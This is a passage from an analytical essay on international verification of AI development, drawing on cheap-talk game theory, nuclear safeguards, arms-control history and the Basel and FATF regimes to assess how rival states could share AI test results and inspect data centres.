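An agency that decides to send a report still has to choose what to put in it. *Cooperation in international banking supervision* (Holthausen and Rønde, 2004) models a similar choice among bank supervisors. Supervisors in different countries share information about a cross-border bank to decide whether to close it, and each cares only about its own country's welfare. They communicate by cheap talk, meaning statements that a supervisor can make freely and that the listener cannot check.

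Suppose most of the bank's depositors live in one country and most of its borrowers in another. If the bank stays open and later fails, the depositors' country suffers most. If it closes early, companies in the borrowers' country lose their credit. The supervisor in the borrowers' country therefore has a reason to describe the loans as sound. The other supervisor knows this and discounts what it hears, even when the loans are sound.

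Holthausen and Rønde find that the supervisors make better closure decisions as the two countries' interests become more alike, but cannot achieve the best possible policy unless those interests match perfectly. In a later version, they add that supervisors close some banks that should stay open and spare some that should close. The bank can escape closure by choosing where to invest, which lets it exploit the supervisors' disagreement. An AI company with laboratories in several countries might similarly choose where to develop its riskiest models.

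The standard theory of cheap talk, set out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), shows how to work out how much information gets through. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired part of the proof and confirmed that the theorem was correct.

To apply it to AI, suppose that a test result is equally likely to have any severity from 0, which is harmless, to 1, which is as bad as the test can show. The agency sees the result and reports to its peers, who then decide how strongly to respond, perhaps by restricting the model in their own markets. The peers want a response equal to the severity. The agency wants a response lower by *b*, because a strong response would slow its own developer. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wanted.

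The agency cannot credibly report an exact number. If its peers believed whatever it told them, an agency with a result of 0.60 and a *b* of 0.05 would report 0.55. The peers would learn to add 0.05, and the agency would then go lower still. Crawford and Sobel show that, in equilibrium, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The agency can then no longer understate a result slightly. It would have to report a lower range, which may produce a response that is too weak even for the agency.

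In Dean's derivation, peers who hear a grade respond at the middle of its range. The border between two grades must lie where the agency is indifferent between the two responses, because otherwise the agency would misreport results near the border. With *N* grades, the border above grade *i* is at *i*/*N* + 2*bi*(*N* − *i*), and *N* grades can exist only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The table shows the most informative outcome in each case.

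| Gap *b* | Grades that survive | Borders between grades | Responses by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.27, 0.70, 0.93 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.45, 0.95 |
| 0.25 or more | None | None | Always 0.50 |

When *b* is 0.2, an agency with a result of exactly 0.9 wants a response of 0.7. The lower grade brings a response of 0.45 and the upper grade brings 0.95, each 0.25 away from what the agency wants. The agency prefers to admit a slightly worse result by giving the upper grade, but prefers the lower grade for a slightly better one.

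Three grades cut the peers' average squared error by about 81 per cent compared with no report, while two grades cut it by only 27 per cent. When the gap is 0.25 or more, peers learn nothing and respond to every result as if it were average.

Agencies can still share some information, mostly about the worst results. An agency that wants a weak response has no reason to exaggerate, so its peers can believe it when it reports the top grade. When *b* is 0.2, a Chinese agency could take an American warning seriously, but the lower grade would cover everything from a harmless result to one at 0.9. The Chinese agency would therefore learn very little from an American report that nothing serious had happened. This is a limited success for the network, because its members most need to hear about severe results.

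Even these grades are not guaranteed, because, as Dean notes, there is always another equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores him. If American testers expect the Chinese side to dismiss their reports, they have no reason to write careful ones, and the Chinese side is then right to dismiss them. Ahdieh's point about familiarity helps the defenders of networks here, since officials who know one another can more easily settle on what a top grade means and expect the others to act on it. But familiarity cannot create more grades than the gap between the two sides allows.

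The agency also suffers from its lack of credibility. When *b* is 0.2, its average loss with two grades is about 0.10. If it could commit to reporting every result exactly, that would fall to 0.04, because peers would no longer respond to mild results as if they might be serious. The agency would want to make that commitment before seeing any results but break it after a bad one, so an outside inspector could help even the agency being inspected.

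Another remedy from Holthausen and Rønde is to hand the decision to a supranational supervisor. They find that this can improve decisions even though the supervisor has no information of its own. The cheap-talk example suggests why. A body that gave equal weight to both countries would want a response halfway between their wishes, which would halve its gap with the reporting agency. When the gap between the two countries is 0.3, peers learn nothing, but the joint body would face a gap of 0.15 and could rely on two grades.

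That remedy goes beyond a network of regulators, and it fits AI poorly. Governments could give a single authority the power to close a bank because closing a bank can be a single decision. But when the American laboratory warns of a dangerous model, the Chinese government decides for itself how to respond, and it may use the information to improve Chinese models as well as to defend Chinese networks.

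### Loyal to the profession or to the government

In the models, an agency wants what its government wants. Defenders of networks can reply that officials also care about their profession and about colleagues abroad. Slaughter quotes Joel Klein, a former US assistant attorney general, praising workshops where officials who pursue international cartels "can meet one another and try to solve common practical problems". Officials who do the same difficult job may come to share goals for it, even if they work for different countries.

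The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis's work offers some support for this reply. According to *Introduction to Symposium on Stavros Gadinis, Three Pathways to Global Standards*, he distinguishes between networks of private firms, regulators and ministries. He finds that expertise drives regulators' networks, while ministries' networks depend on their states' political concerns. If he is right, a network of independent AI testers might behave better than the sceptics predict.

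In the cheap-talk example, professional loyalty reduces the gap *b*. Suppose a government wants a response 0.2 below the severity, but its officials give equal weight to the government's wishes and their peers' needs. The gap then falls from 0.2 to 0.1. There are still two grades, but the border between them falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so peers would hear about the worst 30 per cent of results instead of the worst 10 per cent. A third grade appears only when the gap falls below one-twelfth, about 0.083.

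Loyalty therefore improves reports without making them fully honest. The size of the improvement depends on how much real regulators favour their own firms. CAISI and the British institute look more like the ministries Gadinis describes than like his regulators, because their technical experts work under ministers or political appointees.

Professional honesty also does much more to prevent false statements than to prevent silence. An American tester may refuse to lie to a Chinese colleague but still obey an order to say nothing, and silence is the easier way to shield a developer whose model is unknown abroad.

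### What peers can infer from silence

An agency can safely stay silent only under some conditions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of theory that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In that theory, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses. If peers know that an agency has a test result and can check any result it shows them, even a self-interested agency ends up revealing almost everything.

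Suppose that agencies show results up to 0.5 and withhold worse ones. Peers will assume that a silent agency has a result of about 0.75, the average of the withheld results. An agency with a result of 0.6 would rather show it than let its peers assume 0.75. Once agencies with results of 0.6 show them, peers will assume even worse results from those still silent, so agencies with results of 0.7 have a reason to show theirs too. This continues until only an agency with the very worst result gains nothing by showing it.

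This happens even though the agency is as loyal to its government as before and *b* may be just as large. The sceptical argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that peers cannot check what they are told. If they could check, repeated dealing would reward honesty more often, and an agency would find it hard to protect its developer by keeping quiet.

Peers can already check results on openly published models by repeating the tests. An agency that hid a bad result for such a model would risk exposure within weeks.

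Neither condition holds for the unreleased American model. Beijing does not know that the laboratory tested the model, so it cannot conclude anything from the laboratory's silence. A network could partly fix this if its members agreed to run the same tests on every model above a certain size and to announce when each test was complete, so that a missing result would be obvious. But a government could still conceal that the model existed, and its agency could announce a reassuring result that nobody abroad could verify. To verify it, someone else would have to run the test on the company's own servers, with permission from the company and its government.

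## The case for inspectors, and what inspection costs a rival

Many writers on arms control think that rivals need this kind of check by an outsider. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements and found that strong inspection powers had been vital to the bodies that police nuclear and chemical weapons, and that the treaty on biological weapons had suffered from having none. They expect an AI agreement to need effective verification too. Inspectors can help without making a national agency more honest, because they raise the share of false reports that get caught. In the repeated game, that share helps decide whether honesty is the better strategy.

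Inspectors can also work alongside national agencies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators supervise AI companies and an International AI Agency monitor the regulators, with trial inspections of data centres later. He borrows the arrangement from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors constantly use national reports but never accept them without checking.

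### From national accounts to independent measurement

A state with a full safeguards agreement must set up a national authority to track its nuclear material. The authority tells the IAEA how each plant is laid out and what material it holds, and reports what enters and leaves. About once a year, the plant's operator measures all the nuclear material on site.

The accounts work like a shop's stocktake. A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of material, receives 200 and ships 190 should end with 510. If the operator finds only 508, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal, so the IAEA checks whether the gap is larger than measurement error could explain. It worries most about losses of around 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the amounts it treats as enough for a bomb.

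A dishonest authority could make its accounts balance by inventing figures. Inspectors therefore compare the reports with the plant's records, count the containers, and choose some at random to weigh, scan for radiation or sample for laboratory analysis. The standard agreement requires the IAEA to verify the national authority's findings through independent measurements and observations.

The national reports still save a lot of work, because they commit the state to figures that an inspector can test by sampling. If a state has secretly emptied 50 of a plant's 1,000 containers, an inspector who opens 60 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one.

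The IAEA needs both accounts of nuclear material and access for its inspectors. When its Board passed a resolution on Iran in November 2025, Britain's ambassador said it asked only for what Iran was already obliged to provide. That included unhindered access and precise accounts of nuclear material, she said, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

### How likely detection has to be

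Inspection deters a government from cheating when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from concealment. If a secret training run is worth 30 points to a government and the penalty is 100 points, inspectors must have more than a 30 per cent chance of catching it. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected penalty is only 20 points and the government does better by cheating. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed 150 points to deter it.

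The United States and China can veto UN sanctions, so the penalty for cheating by either would have to come from elsewhere. In the model of arms control agreements in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), the penalty comes mainly from losing the agreement itself. When one side catches the other cheating, both return to the arms race or war that the deal had let them avoid, so the threat is only as strong as the benefits of the deal.

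They also assume a state that cheats successfully will reveal its new weapon, because it wants its rival to know. This gives the rival a second chance to respond. A government with a secret AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for spying or research, so an AI agreement would depend more on catching the training run while it was under way.

Coe and Vaynman reach the surprising result that some deal would always be possible if monitoring did not weaken the monitored state, however much that state could gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see any breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. The cheat would gain nothing it could not have gained by racing openly, and until the breach both sides would have saved the cost of the race. It is therefore puzzling that states so rarely agree to enough monitoring.

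### What inspectors missed, and what they can no longer see

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Their accounting was therefore of little use in detecting the bomb programme that Iraq was pursuing in undeclared buildings. According to Coe and Vaynman, that programme came very close to succeeding. Iraq kept hiding parts of it for years after the war, until the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed them.

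The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires a state to report more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take samples there to look for traces of undeclared work. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 and never ratified it.

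Even with wider powers, inspectors often need a tip. Wasil and colleagues recount that an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that the IAEA then inspected and found violations. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on defectors, spies and whistleblowers to learn where to look for a hidden data centre.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how far a state can violate a treaty when nobody has the right to inspect it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to found the treaty and then built a large secret programme, which defectors eventually exposed. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification and an excessive reliance on self-reporting. Inspectors might still have missed the programme, since much of the equipment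 for growing dangerous bacteria also makes vaccines. But without inspections, the Soviet government had much less reason to fear exposure.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only undeployed ones. The two governments paused inspections during the Covid pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, and President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

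Iran is the clearest current example of a state that owes access and refuses it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had kept the IAEA out of its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. According to Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but not the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

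Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*. That amount contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times what the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The agency can no longer say what has happened to the stockpile.

Diplomacy has not restored access. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that a deal between the United States and Iran required Iran to give inspectors access, but Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In October he pressed Iran again at the UN Security Council, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A right of access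 does not guarantee entry, but it makes a refusal visible. In a regulator network, by contrast, foreign members may never learn that a national agency has withheld a test result.

### Agreements that did without inspectors

States have sometimes limited weapons without on-site inspection. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped American and Soviet missile launchers. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with the failed 1964 talks on a similar freeze and conclude that better satellites made the difference.

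The naval treaties between the world wars worked in a similar way. Governments could limit battleships because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and newspapers and spies would report it. They could not agree on limits for aircraft because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Success in each case depended on whether a rival could detect a serious breach in time to respond, and inspectors were only one way to do that.

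Belfield estimates that the biggest training run of 2030 could require five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. A satellite would have little trouble finding a data centre that size, but its images would not show whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the treaty's Executive Council can stop it. Nobody has demanded one since the treaty took effect in 1997, not even over Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining. A government that demands one may have to reveal what its spies know, may look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand for an inspection in return. The power may still deter some cheats, but the treaty's inspectors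 have relied on routine visits and on investigations of suspected attacks. Members of an AI treaty might find a right to inspect any suspicious building just as hard to use.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which enough access to verify an agreement may also reveal what a rival could exploit. For example, inspectors who check that a military base has no banned missiles also learn how the base is laid out and how to attack it.

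The trade-off sets a minimum and a maximum level of inspection. In the earlier example, inspectors needed enough access to have more than a 30 per cent chance of catching a secret training run. The maximum is the most access a state can allow before its rival learns so much that it would rather attack or race ahead than keep the deal. If the state can safely allow only enough access for a 20 per cent chance of detection, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, even if both sincerely want an agreement.

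Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup.

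High-level American officials read Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had another reason to refuse, which Washington largely failed to notice, and the mistake contributed to the war of 2003. This is a serious problem for the theory that an agency's silence reveals a bad result, because the theory depends on states withholding only bad results. Iran now says that it, too, has another reason to refuse. According to Arab News, its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told an interviewer that the IAEA's request was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry." Iran may also be hiding something, and a rival cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

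Democracies refuse inspections for similar reasons. Britain opposed them in the early 1930s partly because they would have shown how few arms it had, which might have led France to doubt British promises of protection. The United States later rejected a proposal to verify the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. China's long resistance to American inspection of its audit firms reflects the same kind of fear.

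Negotiators can sometimes redesign inspections to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles that would let inspectors visit almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty allowed a narrower set of visits. At one factory, the Americans proposed a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides accepted the treaty knowing that some violations might go undetected.

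A neutral inspectorate might avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that none of them were spying for its rival. Saddam had good reason to doubt both. Some neighbouring rivals, such as Argentina and Brazil, have preferred to inspect each other through a joint agency.

### What an inspector would see in a data centre

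How severe would the trade-off be for AI? A treaty might ban training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which Belfield describes as an emerging threshold for closer scrutiny. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A site with 100,000 of these chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while a site with 1,000 would need about eight years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites.

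Counting the chips would not be enough, because a large site that served customers without training anything would also perform 10²⁶ operations within weeks. The inspectors would have to find out which chips were training and whether several small declared runs were really parts of one large one, and each step would bring them closer to the developer's secrets.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could check | What the check could expose |
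|---|---|---|
| How many chips a site holds | Count them and compare the building with its plans | The state's total computing power |
| How hard the chips are working | Measure electricity use | When a developer is preparing a new model |
| Whether the work is training | Examine patterns in power or data traffic, or read the code | The size of the model and how the developer trains it |
| Whether a declared run is described truthfully | Repeat parts of it from saved copies | The training data, code and weights |
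| Whether there are hidden sites | Study satellite images and visit suspicious buildings | Military and intelligence facilities |

The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the most valuable item in the table. A spy who copies them has the model, whereas an inspector who weighs a container of plutonium doesn't leave with any of it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A good engineer may be able to remember the training methods without copying anything.

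To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors can begin outside the model by checking chips and electricity. Confirming the American laboratory's alarming result would be much more intrusive, because a Chinese inspector would have to watch the model break into computer networks. The inspector would learn how capable the model was and perhaps how to copy the attack. Inspection therefore suits a training limit better than it suits the warning that the laboratory is deciding whether to send.

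How much an inspection exposes depends partly on how governments build their data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends putting AI data centres in separate buildings, away from other computing and from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking a data centre's design during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to make sure that the building has no hidden rooms full of chips. Neither measure helps much with the many existing data centres that serve both civilian and government customers.

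### What governments could use now

The verification methods that best protect privacy are the furthest from ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips. Cloud companies' billing records and rough measurements of power use are available today. The mechanisms most needed for a treaty, including meters inside the chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such a meter and another four years to install it widely. If work started at the end of 2026, rivals could begin to rely on the meters between about 2032 and 2034, which may be too late for governments that expect the race to be over by then.

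Future chips could let a developer prove a claim without revealing much else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would attest to how much computing a training run used. If only a few were available, a developer could reserve them for safety tests on the finished model, so that other governments could trust the results. This would nearly solve the American laboratory's problem, although a truthful result would still reveal something about the model's abilities.

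Simpler tools already show promise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing to AI chips with a coil outside the chip. A program trained on the current from idle chips and permitted work raised an alarm at anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid training in short bursts among permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the coil can help inspectors detect a banned activity without opening up the product.

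The test covered 23.4 hours of recordings, and a real operator would have months to devise a sixth disguise. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a site with 1,000 such monitors would get about 2,700 false alarms a day. The most important weakness is in the first recording, from which the monitor learns what permitted work looks like. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to be confident about what the chips were doing at that time, just as the IAEA has to verify a state's opening inventory.

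Other designs place the check further from the chips or automate it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks that both sides could trust. The design is still schematic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests automated review of the code running on monitored chips, which could confirm that the code was permitted without showing it to a foreign official. But developers might disguise their work to evade the review, and the method cannot check code running in a secret data centre.

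Human inspectors therefore remain central to most plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for monitoring AI chips. Seven use on-site inspectors, and only four use mechanisms on the chips themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two cruder methods that governments could fall back on if they distrust the technical tools. States could show each other everything that runs on their chips, but this would expose nearly everything in the table. They could also switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would expose very little, but the state would lose the income from the chips, so a government would probably accept it only in an emergency.

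For the next few years, the United States and China could probably verify a rough limit on very large training runs at declared sites, if both admitted inspectors. They could be much less sure about hidden sites or small runs.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics think even this relies too heavily on the example of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. One objection is that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology. Others are that AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

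Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed training limit would become less effective over time, whereas a given weight of plutonium will be just as dangerous in ten years. An AI treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection. Ansari also describes a loophole in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. Inspectors who measured only the final training run would miss the larger model.

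Developers may also learn to spread training across many small sites. Ansari notes that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents, although nobody knows whether the method can keep up with the most advanced models. Belfield accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if such methods succeeded. He relies on the present concentration of the industry, in which one to three companies control many of the steps in making an AI chip, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. That advantage may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

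Hatz replies that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. Her review discusses work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other states. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. If they are right, the United States and China would refuse a limit on AI training today even if perfect inspectors were ready to enforce it.

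## What holds financial networks together

Even perfect inspectors can only detect breaches, so there must also be a penalty for committing them. The making of the first Basel standard suggests that a shared fear of crises only partly explains why governments follow banking standards. Supporters of the financial model seldom worry about penalties because they think this fear is enough. Sceptics mostly accept that account of finance and deny only that AI is similar.

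### How Japan came to accept the first Basel Accord

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank that lends $100, using $5 of capital and $95 of deposits, can lose $5 before its depositors are in danger. Capital is expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank that needs only $3 can charge borrowers less than one that must hold $5. A regulator who raises the capital requirement when other countries don't makes domestic banks safer but also helps their foreign competitors.

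American regulators faced this problem after August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not keep paying its foreign debts and much of Latin America followed. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital. The Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the IMF, which many members of Congress saw as a rescue of the banks. Congress approved the money in 1983, but it also ordered regulators to set minimum capital levels and to press other governments to strengthen their banks. A year later, the government had to rescue Continental Illinois, then one of the ten largest American banks, from near collapse.

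The banks complained that tougher rules would help their Japanese rivals, which held much less capital and were quickly taking over international lending. The Basel Committee discussed the problem for years, but its members could not agree on what counted as capital. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, then turned to the Bank of England. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a common standard for their own banks and said they hoped others would adopt it.

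Japanese banks needed to do business in New York and London, where regulators could refuse to let a thinly capitalised foreign bank open or expand. Japan settled its main differences with the United States and Britain in 1987. The Basel Committee published a draft that December, and the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten approved the Basel Accord in July 1988.

The Accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A loan to a company counted in full and a home mortgage counted at half its value. A bank with $100 million of each therefore had $150 million of weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

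Japan did win an important concession. Its banks owned shares they had bought cheaply long before, and the Accord let them count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains as capital. A bank that had paid ¥10 billion for shares now worth ¥50 billion could count ¥18 billion.

### A shared interest, or a bill for Japanese banks

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma*, explained the Accord mainly as a solution to a common problem. Every supervisor wanted safer banks without putting its own at a disadvantage. The debt crisis convinced them that banks had too little capital, and a common standard let them raise it together. Kapstein gave the Anglo-American agreement a central part, but he thought the two governments used their power to solve a problem that others shared.

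Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the Accord was a transfer of wealth. In their account, American politicians had to satisfy both voters angry about the rescue of the banks and the banks themselves, which did not want to bear the cost of new rules alone. An international standard satisfied both by imposing costs on Japanese banks. On this account, Japan was better off before the Accord but signed because the United States and Britain had made it impossible to keep the status quo.

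An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Japan gets 4 points if its banks can hold little capital and still use New York and London, 2 points under the Accord, and nothing if the two centres shut its banks out. Japan will sign to avoid being shut out, even though it ends up with 2 points fewer than before. An outsider who sees only the signature may conclude that everyone gained.

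The order of events favours Oatley and Nabors's account. The demand for a standard began in Congress, the Committee made no progress while Japan could refuse without penalty, and it reached agreement within a year of the Anglo-American announcement. But more than 100 countries eventually adopted the Accord, most without any comparable threat. Their adoption is easier to explain if they also wanted safer banks, or at least wanted investors to think their banks were safe.

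John Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32 per cent over the main announcements of the Accord. Their shares should have fallen if the Accord took money from the banks, so the finding counts against the claim that it transferred wealth away from them. The concession on shares may explain the gain. The finding is weaker evidence of what American officials intended, and it does not explain why Japan resisted until 1987.

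The threat best explains when Japan agreed, while the shared fear of bank failures explains why so many others adopted the standard. Members with enough power can impose a standard on one that would prefer another, so sceptics go too far when they argue that a network works only if its members want the same outcome. But Japan had two reasons to give way that China does not have over AI. It was an American ally that relied on the United States for its defence, and it could regain full access by meeting a published ratio.

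### How a list becomes a cost

FATF routinely uses exclusion, which means denying market access, finance or supplies to those that fail a standard. It keeps two public lists. Countries on the grey list have serious gaps in their controls and have agreed to a plan for closing them. The blacklist is for the worst cases and, according to National Law Review, contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to examine business with Myanmar more closely.

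Most of the harm from grey-listing comes from how private banks respond. If an importer in a grey-listed country wants to pay a supplier in dollars, the importer's bank sends the payment through its account at a New York bank. American law requires the New York bank to consider how well the importer's country controls money laundering, so after a listing it may ask for more documents, charge more or close the account. FATF does not ask for extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, but a bank that earns little from the account may find it simplest to close it.

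In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, written for the IMF, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Inflows also depend on other factors, such as a country's growth and debts, so they used a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic variables to control for.

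That figure is probably the best known in the debate, but it deserves some caution because the weak institutions that lead FATF to list a country may also drive investors away. Statistical controls can correct for those weaknesses only where the data measure them. Other studies found smaller effects. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records of payments between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments but sent no fewer. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect on international bank flows. Listing clearly hurts some countries, but nobody has established how much it hurts a typical one.

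Even an uncertain cost may change a government's policy. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries passed FATF-compliant laws against financing terrorism sooner than others, and she traced much of the pressure to banks and investors. A finance minister who cares little about terrorist financing may still care about the price of foreign loans. Governments can therefore comply for this reason without sharing an interest in the standard itself.

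The pressure works partly because a country can get off the list. FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October 2026, after they completed their plans and its assessors visited to check. Bulgaria's reforms included better information about who ultimately owns companies, according to Вести.ru's *FATF*, a Russian news report. Other members lose nothing when a country leaves the list, because their banks regain a customer and the country has better laws.

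FATF has also grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, so membership alone does not protect a country from being listed. A country's size seems to protect it much more than membership does.

### Russia outside the room but off the lists

FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. FATF had never suspended a member before. Russia can no longer take part in FATF's meetings, but it still has to meet FATF's standards and still belongs to its regional partner for Eurasia. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but FATF has not put Russia on either its blacklist or its grey list.

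FATF's members decide by consensus, and they include China and India, which continued to trade heavily with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. If FATF had blacklisted Russia, their banks would have been expected to treat that trade as dangerous. The EU, which needed no agreement from either country, added Russia to its own list of high-risk countries in 2025. Governments acting together outside FATF also took the measures that did most to cut Russia off from Western finance, such as freezing its central bank's reserves.

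Russia still appears to care about FATF's lists. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of its central bank, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that the bank was preparing for a FATF assessment in 2028, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026). The fear of being listed can apparently survive a breakdown in relations, but FATF's members could not agree to list Russia, which had partners among them.

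### The United States returns to a low rating

The US record on company ownership information shows how FATF can influence a powerful member for a while and then lose that influence. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found "serious gaps" in access to this information. Companies began reporting their owners to the Treasury in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. FATF then raised the US rating on the relevant Recommendation from non-compliant to largely compliant, as it announced in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

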